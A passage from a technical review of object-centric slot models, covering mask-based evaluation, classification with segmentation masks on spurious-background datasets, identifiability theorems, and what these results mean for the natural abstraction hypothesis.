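| Answers correctly, using the umbrella's slot | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Answers correctly, using the person's slot | 1 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Splits the umbrella evenly over two slots and answers correctly, using one half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers incorrectly, using the umbrella's slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only AwGA distinguishes the first two cases. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to check what an answer was based on, or to edit the umbrella by changing its slot.

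AwGA can't be used to determine whether better masks make slots more useful, because mask accuracy is part of the score. If a model's masks became more accurate while its answers and the influence of each slot stayed the same, its AwGA would generally rise. A higher AwGA among models with better masks would therefore be weak evidence that those models give better answers.

In the published scores, AwGA ranks the eight models much as a segmentation score does. Its rank correlation with mIoU is 0.88 when the language model is Phi-2 and 0.92 when it is Qwen2-7B, while its rank correlations with accuracy are only 0.17 and -0.04, respectively. With both language models, FT-DINOSAUR ranks second on AwGA but seventh on accuracy.

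AwGA also penalises any use of other slots, even though such use is sometimes legitimate. A slot that holds the sea can help a model recognise a surfboard, just as context helps people recognise objects. The measure of influence is also imperfect. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with another common method, the new ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.77 with the original.

A test that did not use the masks would be more helpful for this question. Researchers could remove one slot at a time and record which answers changed. If removing a slot changed the answers about one object but few other answers, the model would have kept its information about that object separate. Researchers could then compare this result with mIoU across models, which would fairly test whether models with better masks also keep information about different objects more separate.

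## Image classification with better and worse masks

Rubinstein and colleagues kept an image classifier fixed and changed only the source of its masks. This comes closer to testing segmentation quality itself than a correlation across finished models does. Better masks made the classifier more accurate when the researchers used the correct answer to pick out the object. Without that help, picking the right object was often a bigger problem than outlining it.

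### Cutting out objects and classifying them

Their method, Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), needs no training. It relies on CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, each consisting of "A photo of" and the name of a class. OCCAM has five steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into masks. The researchers discard masks that are tiny, fall into more than 30 pieces or cover most of the image's corners and edges.
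2. For each remaining mask, they paint everything outside it grey, crop the image to a square around the object and resize the crop to fill the frame.
3. CLIP encodes each crop separately and gives every class a probability.
4. A rule picks the crop that seems to show the main object.
5. CLIP's prediction for that crop becomes the prediction for the whole image.

The masks came from either FT-DINOSAUR, run with five slots, or High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), a model trained on human-drawn outlines. On the crowded synthetic scenes of MOVi-E, FT-DINOSAUR had an mBO of 29.9 and HQES had 63.8. SAM had a higher mBO than both, but the researchers preferred HQES because they could confirm that it had not been trained on any of the test datasets with misleading backgrounds.

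The experiment used FT-DINOSAUR's masks but not its slots, and CLIP encoded the pixels inside each mask. It therefore tests whether better masks help when a separate network turns each region into a vector. It can't show whether a slot model with better masks has better slots.

The test images have backgrounds that can mislead a classifier. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on pictures of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) and other work on the dataset compare the four combinations of bird and background, and the score is the accuracy on the worst of the four. The version of ImageNet-9 in this experiment places objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds from other classes. ImageNet-D contains generated images of objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

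The table gives accuracy in per cent with a large version of CLIP, ViT-L.

| Masks | Rule for picking the object | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Uses the true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | Uses the true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | No label | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | No label | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |

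### What better masks added

When given the true label, the rule picks the crop for which CLIP gives the correct class the highest probability. Under this rule, replacing FT-DINOSAUR masks with HQES masks raised accuracy by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on ImageNet-9 and 10.3 on ImageNet-D. The encoder and the classes stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the masks.

Some of the difference could have come from the number of masks, though. Suppose CLIP gives "duck" a low probability for the crop of the duck but, by chance, a high one for a crop of some reeds. The rule then picks the reeds, and the image counts as correct. A model that produces more masks has more chances of this happening, just as a model with more slots does under loss matching. FT-DINOSAUR was limited to five masks, while HQES had no fixed number.

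The researchers checked for this problem in a random sample of 100 Waterbirds images with HQES masks, and the rule picked something other than the bird in only five. HQES also kept its lead under the rule that doesn't use labels, where extra masks are more likely to cause mistakes than to prevent them. The better outlines therefore probably account for most of the improvement.

On Waterbirds, true masks gave an accuracy of 96.7 per cent, only 0.7 points higher than HQES's masks. On UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars on city and country backgrounds, accuracy was 87.2 per cent without masks, 98.4 with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 100 with HQES's. HQES's mBO of 63.8 may overstate the room for improvement on Waterbirds, because it was measured on scenes with many objects, which are much harder to segment than a single bird.

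The returns from better masks diminished less with a smaller classifier. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.9 per cent without masks, 83.3 with FT-DINOSAUR's and 92.5 with HQES's. On ImageNet-9, FT-DINOSAUR's masks lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 80.6, even with the true label, while HQES's raised it to 85.6. A stronger classifier may be less affected by ragged outlines or leftover background.

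Rubinstein and colleagues also compare OCCAM with earlier methods for dealing with misleading backgrounds, the best of which reached 91.8 per cent on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50. OCCAM reached 92.5 per cent, but it used each test image's label, which the earlier methods did not. Without the label, OCCAM reached only 86.8 per cent, even with the larger version of CLIP.

### Choosing the right object

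The rule that doesn't use labels picks the crop about which five versions of CLIP are, on average, most certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and equal probabilities give 0.69. The rule therefore prefers the first crop.

With this rule, masks lost most of their benefit on Waterbirds, and results on ImageNet-9 were worse than with the whole image. An even simpler rule, which picks the crop with the highest probability for any class, scored 78.6 per cent on Waterbirds with HQES masks, five points below CLIP without masks. These rules probably do poorly because CLIP can be confidently wrong. A crop of open sea might strongly match the name of a seabird, and the entropy would not show that the bird is missing.

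On Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, knowing which object to classify mattered more than having better masks. With HQES masks, using the true label to choose the object added 9.2 points of accuracy on Waterbirds and 6.6 on ImageNet-9. On ImageNet-D, better masks mattered slightly more. Switching from FT-DINOSAUR's masks to HQES's added 8.0 points without the label and 10.3 with it, while using the label added 5.3 points with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 7.6 with HQES's. Even without labels, both sets of masks greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-D, so an imperfect rule for choosing the object can still help when the background is misleading enough.

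These differences barely showed in a separate test of the two rules. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often each rule would rank a crop of the main object above another crop. The rule with the true label did so 90.1 per cent of the time and the entropy rule 89.6 per cent. But the backgrounds in these photographs were not chosen to mislead, and ranking the main object above one other crop is easier than ranking it above all of them. If an image had nine other crops and the comparisons were independent, a rule that was right in each comparison 90 per cent of the time would rank the main object first in only 39 per cent of images.

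A small amount of annotation may help with the choice. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a method that uses 287 hand-labelled masks to learn to separate foreground from background in the Waterbirds training set.

A question about an image may identify the relevant object. Dey and colleagues used an object detector to find the things a question mentions, then blacked out the rest of the image before giving it to a vision-language model. This raised Qwen-2.5-VL's score on POPE from 78.7 to 81.9 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's from 80.5 to 81.7. Both models gained about one point on CV-Bench. The POPE results may overstate the benefit, because POPE asks whether an object is present. If the detector finds nothing, the whole image should be black, which makes the right answer fairly obvious.

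### When the classifier still sees the background

OCCAM can also use AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole image along with a mask showing where to focus. With AlphaCLIP, better masks helped about half as much, or less. When the true label was used, HQES's advantage over FT-DINOSAUR fell from 3.9 points to 2.2 on Waterbirds, from 1.4 to zero on ImageNet-9 and from 10.3 to 4.8 on ImageNet-D.

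Mask errors do more damage when the image outside the mask is removed. If a mask leaves out a bird's head, the head is missing from CLIP's input but not from AlphaCLIP's. A stray patch of mask on the far side of the image also widens the crop, which makes the bird smaller. However, the background that AlphaCLIP keeps can still cause errors. With HQES masks and the true label, AlphaCLIP scored 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 96.0 for CLIP with grey backgrounds.

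The two mask sources worked about equally well with AlphaCLIP on CounterAnimals, a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Its Common half shows animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and its Counter half shows them in less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt.

| Masks with AlphaCLIP | Common | Counter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 62.0 | 17.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 85.8 | 70.5 | 15.3 |
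| HQES | 84.4 | 69.2 | 15.2 |

FT-DINOSAUR's masks gave slightly higher accuracy than HQES's on both halves, despite FT-DINOSAUR's much lower mBO on MOVi-E. But with grey backgrounds and ordinary CLIP, better masks narrowed the gap between the halves, from 15.0 points without masks to 12.7 with FT-DINOSAUR's and 8.5 with HQES's.

Rubinstein and colleagues infer from the remaining 8.5-point gap that the Counter photographs are harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. If they are right, better masks could not close the gap completely. But HQES may also outline animals less accurately in unusual surroundings, in which case segmentation errors would explain some of the gap.

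### Which mask score matches the results

FG-ARI would be a poor way to choose masks for cutting out objects, because it doesn't penalise a mask for including background. The EditCLEVR experiment illustrates this. In it, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish averaged the same DINO features inside different masks. The table gives the pass rates (%) on familiar combinations of properties for the linear probe and a larger one with two hidden layers.

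| Masks | FG-ARI | IoU | Linear probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True masks | 1 | 1 | 85.6 | 93.7 |
| SAM 2 | 0.913 | 0.270 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| DINOSAUR | 0.975 | 0.098 | 21.0 | 55.5 |

DINOSAUR's masks had a higher FG-ARI than SAM 2's but gave much worse results with the linear probe. DINOSAUR's masks separated the objects well but covered a lot of extra pixels. IoU penalises extra pixels, and it ranked the two sets of masks in the same order as the probe results.

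The larger probe nearly eliminated SAM 2's advantage. The plain background of these scenes probably affects the averaged features fairly predictably, and a larger probe can learn to correct for it. True masks remained far ahead, so the probe couldn't compensate for everything.

Part of SAM 2's shortfall arose because the researchers normally matched each object to a single mask. When they instead combined features from several overlapping masks, weighted by IoU, the linear probe's pass rate rose from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent.

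### Should segmentation remain the goal?

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that object-centric learning has largely achieved its goal of isolating objects. HQES finds objects in unfamiliar images much better than slot models do, handles any number of objects and works with any image encoder. In a workshop version of the paper, *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations in the Era of Foundational Segmentation Models*, they write that segmentation is "no longer the main barrier". They want researchers to test what separating objects is useful for, and to look for tasks where slot models do better than segmentation models.

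They also defend the researchers who relied on the old benchmarks. In a synthetic scene, the true properties of every object are known, so researchers can check directly whether each slot describes one object. These properties are usually unknown in photographs, so checking which part of the image each slot reconstructs is a reasonable substitute.

Encoding each crop separately has an advantage over slots, because the vector for one object can't contain information about another object outside its crop. But the crop loses the object's position and original size, which would have to be added back for tasks that may need them, such as robotics or answering questions about spatial relations. The encoder also has to run separately for every object, and the entropy rule multiplies the number of runs by five.

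The strongest objection is that HQES learned from human annotation, while slot models are supposed to discover objects without it. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that the field should use whatever data is available, and that infants also learn from motion, depth and other senses, not just still images. The comparison with infants is a good argument for training slot models on video and depth, but a weaker one for using outlines drawn by adults, which infants don't get. The objection matters less to someone building a classifier, who has little reason to avoid annotation, than to someone studying whether a model can discover objects without it, which a supervised segmenter can't show.

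Some slot researchers accept much of the criticism. Singh and colleagues agree that finding objects is a poor proxy for the field's broader aims. They still compare only unsupervised models, because learning without labels was the original goal, and good masks still raise their combined score. Kapl and colleagues defend slots differently, arguing that they generalise better when computation or the amount or variety of data is limited. OCCAM doesn't test this, since it uses a large pretrained classifier and trains nothing.

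Dey and colleagues are more critical of slots but still think segmentation matters. The masks that improved their vision-language model's answers had an mBO of 36.3, compared with 27.7 for the weaker set. This gap is much smaller than the one between FT-DINOSAUR and HQES on MOVi-E. They also found that explicit masks may be unnecessary for some of this work. A simple classifier trained on annotated images predicted from two DINOv2 patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. For small objects it was right 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent for FT-DINOSAUR's masks, although FT-DINOSAUR did better on large objects.

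Sharp masks also leave some problems unsolved. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) reports that supervision from SAM 2's masks beat its own object-centric method on two measures of how well objects were separated. But SAM 2 couldn't identify the same object across scenes, and it missed objects that entered a scene later unless someone pointed them out.

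Other researchers also treat masks and representations as separate problems. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) takes the masks as given and focuses on learning good object vectors from few images. *Context Matters* (2025) uses masks to train a network on whole objects instead of arbitrary patches, and got the same results with unsupervised masks as with SAM's. The network overfitted to the objects' shapes when the masks had exact outlines, so the researchers expanded each mask to a box, and this rough location was enough for training.

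In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) trained SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans, then used the model's internal vector for each tumour to predict the type of cancer or whether it would return. Different ways of preparing the scans gave similar segmentation scores but substantially changed how much information about the tumours the vectors contained. So even in a model trained on true masks, the segmentation score was an unreliable guide to what the object vectors contained.

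## What the results imply for the claim that learners converge on the same abstractions

The comparative studies provide little evidence for or against the claim that different learners converge on the same concepts. They score models against human annotation rather than against each other, and a good mask doesn't show that a slot has captured its object. Recent theory gives conditions under which slots must capture the objects in a scene. Any two models that met these conditions would agree about the objects, but existing slot models only partly meet them.

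### What the hypothesis claims

In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox only requires knowing how far the gear has turned. The second claim is that a wide range of learners find roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use.

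Any of these claims could fail separately. There might be many equally good summaries of the world, so that different learners choose different ones, or learners might agree on concepts that people don't recognise. If all three claims are true, it should be much easier to translate between an AI system's concepts and our own, which is why Wentworth is interested in them.

The hypothesis allows some learners to lack concepts that others have. In a reply to comments on the post, Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe near the equator that never needs a concept of snow. The claim is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. Wentworth's evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if there were too many possible meanings.

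One sceptical commenter distinguished the modest claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is a unique set of them, and rejected the stronger claim because cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently. Another argued that concepts depend on the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked their progress relative to a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and had great difficulty understanding Western maps. Slots could depend on the task too. A robot that picks up mugs by the handle might need a separate slot for the handle, while a robot that counts mugs would not.

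Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be useful. They are the information that is relevant to many different things in many places, so they are likely to be relevant to whatever a particular agent cares about. If objects are natural abstractions, a model that represents them correctly should therefore do well on many tasks. But this expectation is about what the slots contain, and it applies to masks only if slots with good masks also tend to have good contents.

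### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of the hypothesis precise in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same part of the world. Their models make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

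The answer depends on two conditions. Mediation means that the latent $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that they are independent once the latent is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either observation is enough to work out the latent, at least approximately:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

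Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the latent, in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. For example, the colour of a bike in a photograph is redundant because any of several small patches shows it. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at a steady temperature, where the observations are two well-separated chunks of the gas. The table compares the temperature with two other possible latents.

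| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Exact state of every particle in the first chunk | Yes | No, the second chunk doesn't reveal it |
| Whether the temperature is above 20°C | No, the chunks still share the exact temperature | Yes |

Similarly, two distant parts of a gear both show how far it has turned. Once that is known, the small random movements of the atoms in one part reveal almost nothing about those in the other, apart from the gear's temperature.

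Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. This is because the mediating latent must contain all the information the two observations share, and a redundant latent contains only shared information. In the table, knowing the exact state of the first chunk is enough to tell whether the gas is above 20°C.

So if Alice's latent is natural, she can always work it out from Bob's, as long as his satisfies mediation. The reverse is also true. Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice to work out her latent in both cases, it has to be recoverable from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

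The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. For comparison, a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

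The theorem doesn't show that learners will use natural latents. Bob, for example, could remember the state of every particle. Wentworth and Lorell argue for convergence only informally. They say that a learner with limited memory should tend to keep the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, and that a learner that can't rely on any single input should track information available in several places. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent.

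It isn't clear that the contents of a good slot would qualify. If the observations are patches of a red cube, each patch shows the colour but not that the object is a cube. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical account of the same ideas, raises the same problem for dogs, since no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. In a reply, apparently one of the post's authors accepts that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts and says they are still working on a better one.

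The commenter considers using moments in time as the observations instead. That would work better for a cube in a video, whose colour and shape are visible in many separate frames, but less well for the cube's position if someone kept moving it.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

Testing the hypothesis requires deciding how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on this, but the choice can change the result. For example, two patches of the bike might each show its colour. We can write the same information as the average of the two patches and the difference between them. Only the average then shows the colour, so the colour is no longer redundant.

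The theorem also addresses only whether one latent determines another, not how easy it is to translate between them. Two models could hold the same information about an object in forms so different that no practical method could convert one into the other. They would share an abstraction in the theorem's sense, but a linear probe might succeed on one and fail on the other. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against convergence. A very large probe has the opposite problem, because it might learn the concept from its training labels and make convergence look stronger than it is.

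The wording of the hypothesis also makes it hard to refute. Because it covers "a wide variety" of learners, one pair of models that disagreed would be only weak evidence against it. A fair test would require stating in advance which learners should agree, about what, and how closely.

Wentworth originally planned to calculate the abstractions in simulated systems, train learners on those systems and check whether the learners had found the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell describe the conditions in their 2025 paper as a first step. The paper is mathematical and contains no such experiment. The synthetic scenes that researchers use for slot models would be convenient for one, because every object's true properties are known.

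### When slots must recover the objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, prove that under certain assumptions, a model trained without labels has to find the true objects. They imagine that a generator f draws each scene x from K true slots, each of which contains the variables of one object, such as its colour, size and position:

$$x = f(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

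A model identifies the slots if each true slot $z_k$ has exactly one learned slot $\hat{z}_j$ for which

$$\hat{z}_j = h_k(z_k)$$

where $h_k$ is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Suppose an object has a size of 2 and a brightness of 0.5. A learned slot that held the sum and the difference of these numbers, 2.5 and 1.5, would qualify, because they are enough to work out the size and brightness. A slot that held only the sum would not, because it has lost information. Nor would a slot that held both numbers and also the size of a neighbouring object, because it would no longer depend on one object alone.

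The proof makes two assumptions about the generator. The first is compositionality, which means that no pixel depends on more than one slot. The second is irreducibility, which means that the parts of an object share information. To make this precise, Brady and colleagues take any division of an object's pixels into two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and require that

$$\text{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) < \text{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \text{rank}(J_{S_2})$$

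where J is the matrix of rates at which the pixels change as the slot's variables change. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can change.

In a square with four variables (brightness, size and two position coordinates), the left and right halves each depend on all four. Their combined rank is 4, which is less than the sum of their separate ranks, 8, so the halves belong together. If a single slot instead drew a square from two of its variables and a disc from two others, the combined rank and the sum of the separate ranks would both be 4, so the slot would be drawing two objects.

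Under the theorem, a model identifies the true slots if its encoder is invertible, its decoder is also compositional, and its slots contain as many numbers in total as the true ones. The equal length forces the model to keep objects whole. Suppose a scene has two objects, A and B, with three variables each, and the model has two slots of three numbers. If one slot drew A and half of B while the other drew the rest of B, the slots would need more than three numbers in total for B, because both would have to store the information its halves share. With the three numbers for A, the model would need more than the six it has.

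The proof doesn't assume that objects occur independently. This matters because real objects often don't. Coffee cups are often on tables, and a method that grouped together whatever occurred together might treat a cup and a table as one object.

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder is from being compositional. Their measure adds up, over all pixels n and all pairs of slots, the product of the two slots' effects on the pixel:

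$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert$$

The penalty C is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. The 180 trained models had two, three or five slots, with six weights for this penalty and ten random starting points. The data were lists of numbers generated to fit the assumptions, not images. Models with low reconstruction error and low C recovered the true slots, and models that failed to reduce C did worse.

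Brady and colleagues then tested MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes. Recovery again tended to improve as reconstruction error and C fell, even though none of these models is trained to reduce C. But the models did not meet the assumption about length, because they had four slots of 16 numbers each, while five variables were enough to describe each object.

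### What a correct mask leaves out

In this theory, recovering the objects implies finding their outlines. If a learned slot is an invertible function of one object's variables and the reconstruction is exact, changing the slot can only affect that object's pixels. But when slots have spare capacity, a model can find the outlines without recovering the objects. A slot can contain information about other objects, and if the decoder ignores that information, it doesn't affect the image or the masks.

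Brady and colleagues found signs of this in all the existing models they tested. For each learned slot, they measured how well a predictor could recover the variables of the slot's own object, then subtracted the best result for any other object. A slot that predicted its own object with an R² of 0.95 and a neighbour with 0.30 would score 0.65. The subtracted part was above zero for all three kinds of model. This fits Dang-Nhu's result for GENESIS, where removing a penalty improved the masks while the slots became less specific to single objects.

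A slot with a correct mask can also lack information about its object if the model doesn't reconstruct the image exactly, which may explain why DINOSAURv2 has trouble with questions about colour in CLEVR.

Recovering an object's variables requires more than a correct mask, but it still doesn't guarantee a useful slot. The function $h_k$ only has to be smooth and invertible, and it can be so complicated that a small probe can't recover the variables from the slot. A slot model could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be a poor choice for training a small downstream model on little data.

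The assumptions are also unrealistic for most photographs. A pixel depends on more than one object if it shows a reflection or a table seen through a glass, or if it lies on the boundary where one object hides part of another. Brady and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and they tested existing models on only one simple image dataset.

### New combinations of objects

A model that recovers objects in familiar scenes may fail when the same objects appear in new combinations. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. They assume that the training scenes show every state each object can be in, but not every combination. For example, a model might see red squares in some images and blue triangles in others, and then have to represent an image with both.

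The decoder needs to be additive, which means that it draws each slot separately and adds up the results:

$$\hat{f}(\hat{z}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(\hat{z}_k)$$

If such a model has recovered the objects in the training scenes, its decoder will also draw new combinations of them correctly, because it draws each slot independently of the others. But the encoder is trained only on familiar scenes, so it may incorrectly encode a new combination that the decoder could have drawn correctly.

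Wiedemer and colleagues' solution is to let the model create its own new combinations. It takes some slots from one training image and some from another to make a mixed set $z'$, draws the resulting scene, and encodes the drawing again. An extra term in the training loss penalises any difference between the slots it started with and the slots it gets back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g}(\hat{f}(z')) - z' \rVert^2$$

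where $\hat{g}$ is the encoder. They prove that a model with an additive, compositional decoder that reduces both this loss and the reconstruction error to zero will recover the objects in every combination. The theorem also requires that the training scenes have no gaps, so that any scene halfway between two training scenes could have been one as well.

Slot Attention doesn't meet these requirements. Its masks must add up to one at every pixel, so each slot affects how the others are drawn. Wiedemer and colleagues changed Slot Attention one step at a time and tested it on images of two shapes on a black background. The training images covered only a narrow range of combinations. The table shows the R² for predicting each object's variables from its slot and for reconstructing the image.

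| Version of Slot Attention | Variables, familiar | Variables, new | Image, familiar | Image, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Also trained on mixed slots | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Also starts from fixed slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

All four versions did equally well on familiar combinations, so neither a property probe nor the reconstruction error on those images could have revealed how they differed on new ones. Most of the improvement on new combinations came from training on mixed slots. The additive decoder made little difference by itself, and its gain of 0.02 in predicting the variables was well within the variation between runs.

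These R² values measure whether a slot contains information about its own object. Unlike Brady and colleagues' score, they don't subtract information about other objects, so a value of 0.99 doesn't show that the slot satisfied the full definition. The experiment also has no mask scores and excludes images in which one object hides another.

The theorem covers new combinations of objects, not objects with new combinations of properties. If a model has never seen a small leather teapot, the training scenes don't show every state an object can be in. Kapl and colleagues tested objects with new combinations of properties, so the theorem doesn't predict how slots should do on their tests. Slot models may still succeed where the theorem doesn't apply, since Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* that object-centric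 models can also generalise to new combinations of an object's properties.

### What comparisons of slot models can test

If two models both identify the true slots, their slots must be translatable into each other. Suppose model A's slot for an object is $h_A(z)$ and model B's is $h_B(z)$. Then

$$\hat{z}_A = h_A\!\left(h_B^{-1}(\hat{z}_B)\right)$$

so A's slot can be calculated from B's without knowing the object's true variables. Brady and colleagues don't present their theorem as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it does amount to a proof of convergence for one narrow class of learners.

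The experiments allow a rough estimate of how closely two imperfect models must agree. If two predictors each read the same property from a different model's slots with an R² of r, the correlation between their predictions must be at least 2r - 1. If Wiedemer and colleagues' averages are typical of a single property, predictions from two runs of standard Slot Attention would have a correlation of at least 0.98 on familiar combinations, but the minimum falls to 0.62 on new ones. The runs therefore almost certainly agreed about the objects in familiar scenes, but only on the properties the researchers chose to predict, and the scenes contained only two shapes on a black background.

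Most studies that compare slot models were not designed to measure agreement. Dittadi and colleagues, for example, compared the scores of their repeated training runs but not the slots. Researchers could measure agreement directly by matching the slots of two models on the same images and training a predictor to calculate one model's slots from the other's. They would also have to check that each slot predicted its match in the other model much better than it predicted that model's other slots.

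Segmentation scores can't replace such a test, because two models with the same score may or may not agree. In the small image with objects A and B of four pixels each, a model that recovers A and splits B in half has an ARI of 0.70. A second model that recovers B and splits A in half also scores 0.70, but the ARI between the two models' masks is only 0.30. If both models had recovered A and split B in the same place, each would still score 0.70 against the annotation, but their ARI with each other would be 1.

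A mask score measures, to some extent, whether a model divides a scene the way people did. But a low score is weak evidence against the hypothesis. A model that gives a car's wheels their own slots will score lower if the annotator outlined the whole car, even though wheels are a human concept too. Wentworth allows for people using finer or coarser abstractions of the same thing.

A high score is also weak evidence for convergence, because the designers of slot models build in a bias toward objects. As Dittadi explains, object-centric learning assumes that scenes are made up of discrete entities with properties and relationships. Agreement among such models would show only that learners with the same bias find the same objects, while the hypothesis covers a much wider range of learners.

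Networks without slots are more informative about whether learners converge on the same abstractions. Nobody designed DINO to represent a scene as separate objects, yet clusters of its patch vectors can match the objects better than some slot models do. This is modest evidence that objects are a natural way to divide up images. But people took the photographs DINO learned from, and they tend to point cameras at things they consider objects, so human concepts may have influenced the training data.

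Wentworth and Lorell cite broader evidence for convergence, namely the success of merging separately trained networks and an investigation by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations. This evidence is about networks in general and doesn't show that they divide scenes into the same objects.

The results on usefulness are also hard to interpret as a test of the hypothesis. We would expect slots that recover objects to be widely useful, but the studies mostly correlated usefulness with mask scores. Those scores didn't predict how well models answer questions, which could mean that recovering objects isn't very useful, or just that mask scores are a poor measure of recovery. The second explanation seems more likely because slots with accurate masks can contain information about several objects.

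Property probes come closer to measuring recovery, and they predicted question answering fairly well on synthetic scenes. That fits the hypothesis, but it would be unsurprising even if the hypothesis were false, because most of the questions were about the same properties the probes tested, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A model that represented the scene in terms of other, equally natural concepts would have done badly on both the probes and the questions.
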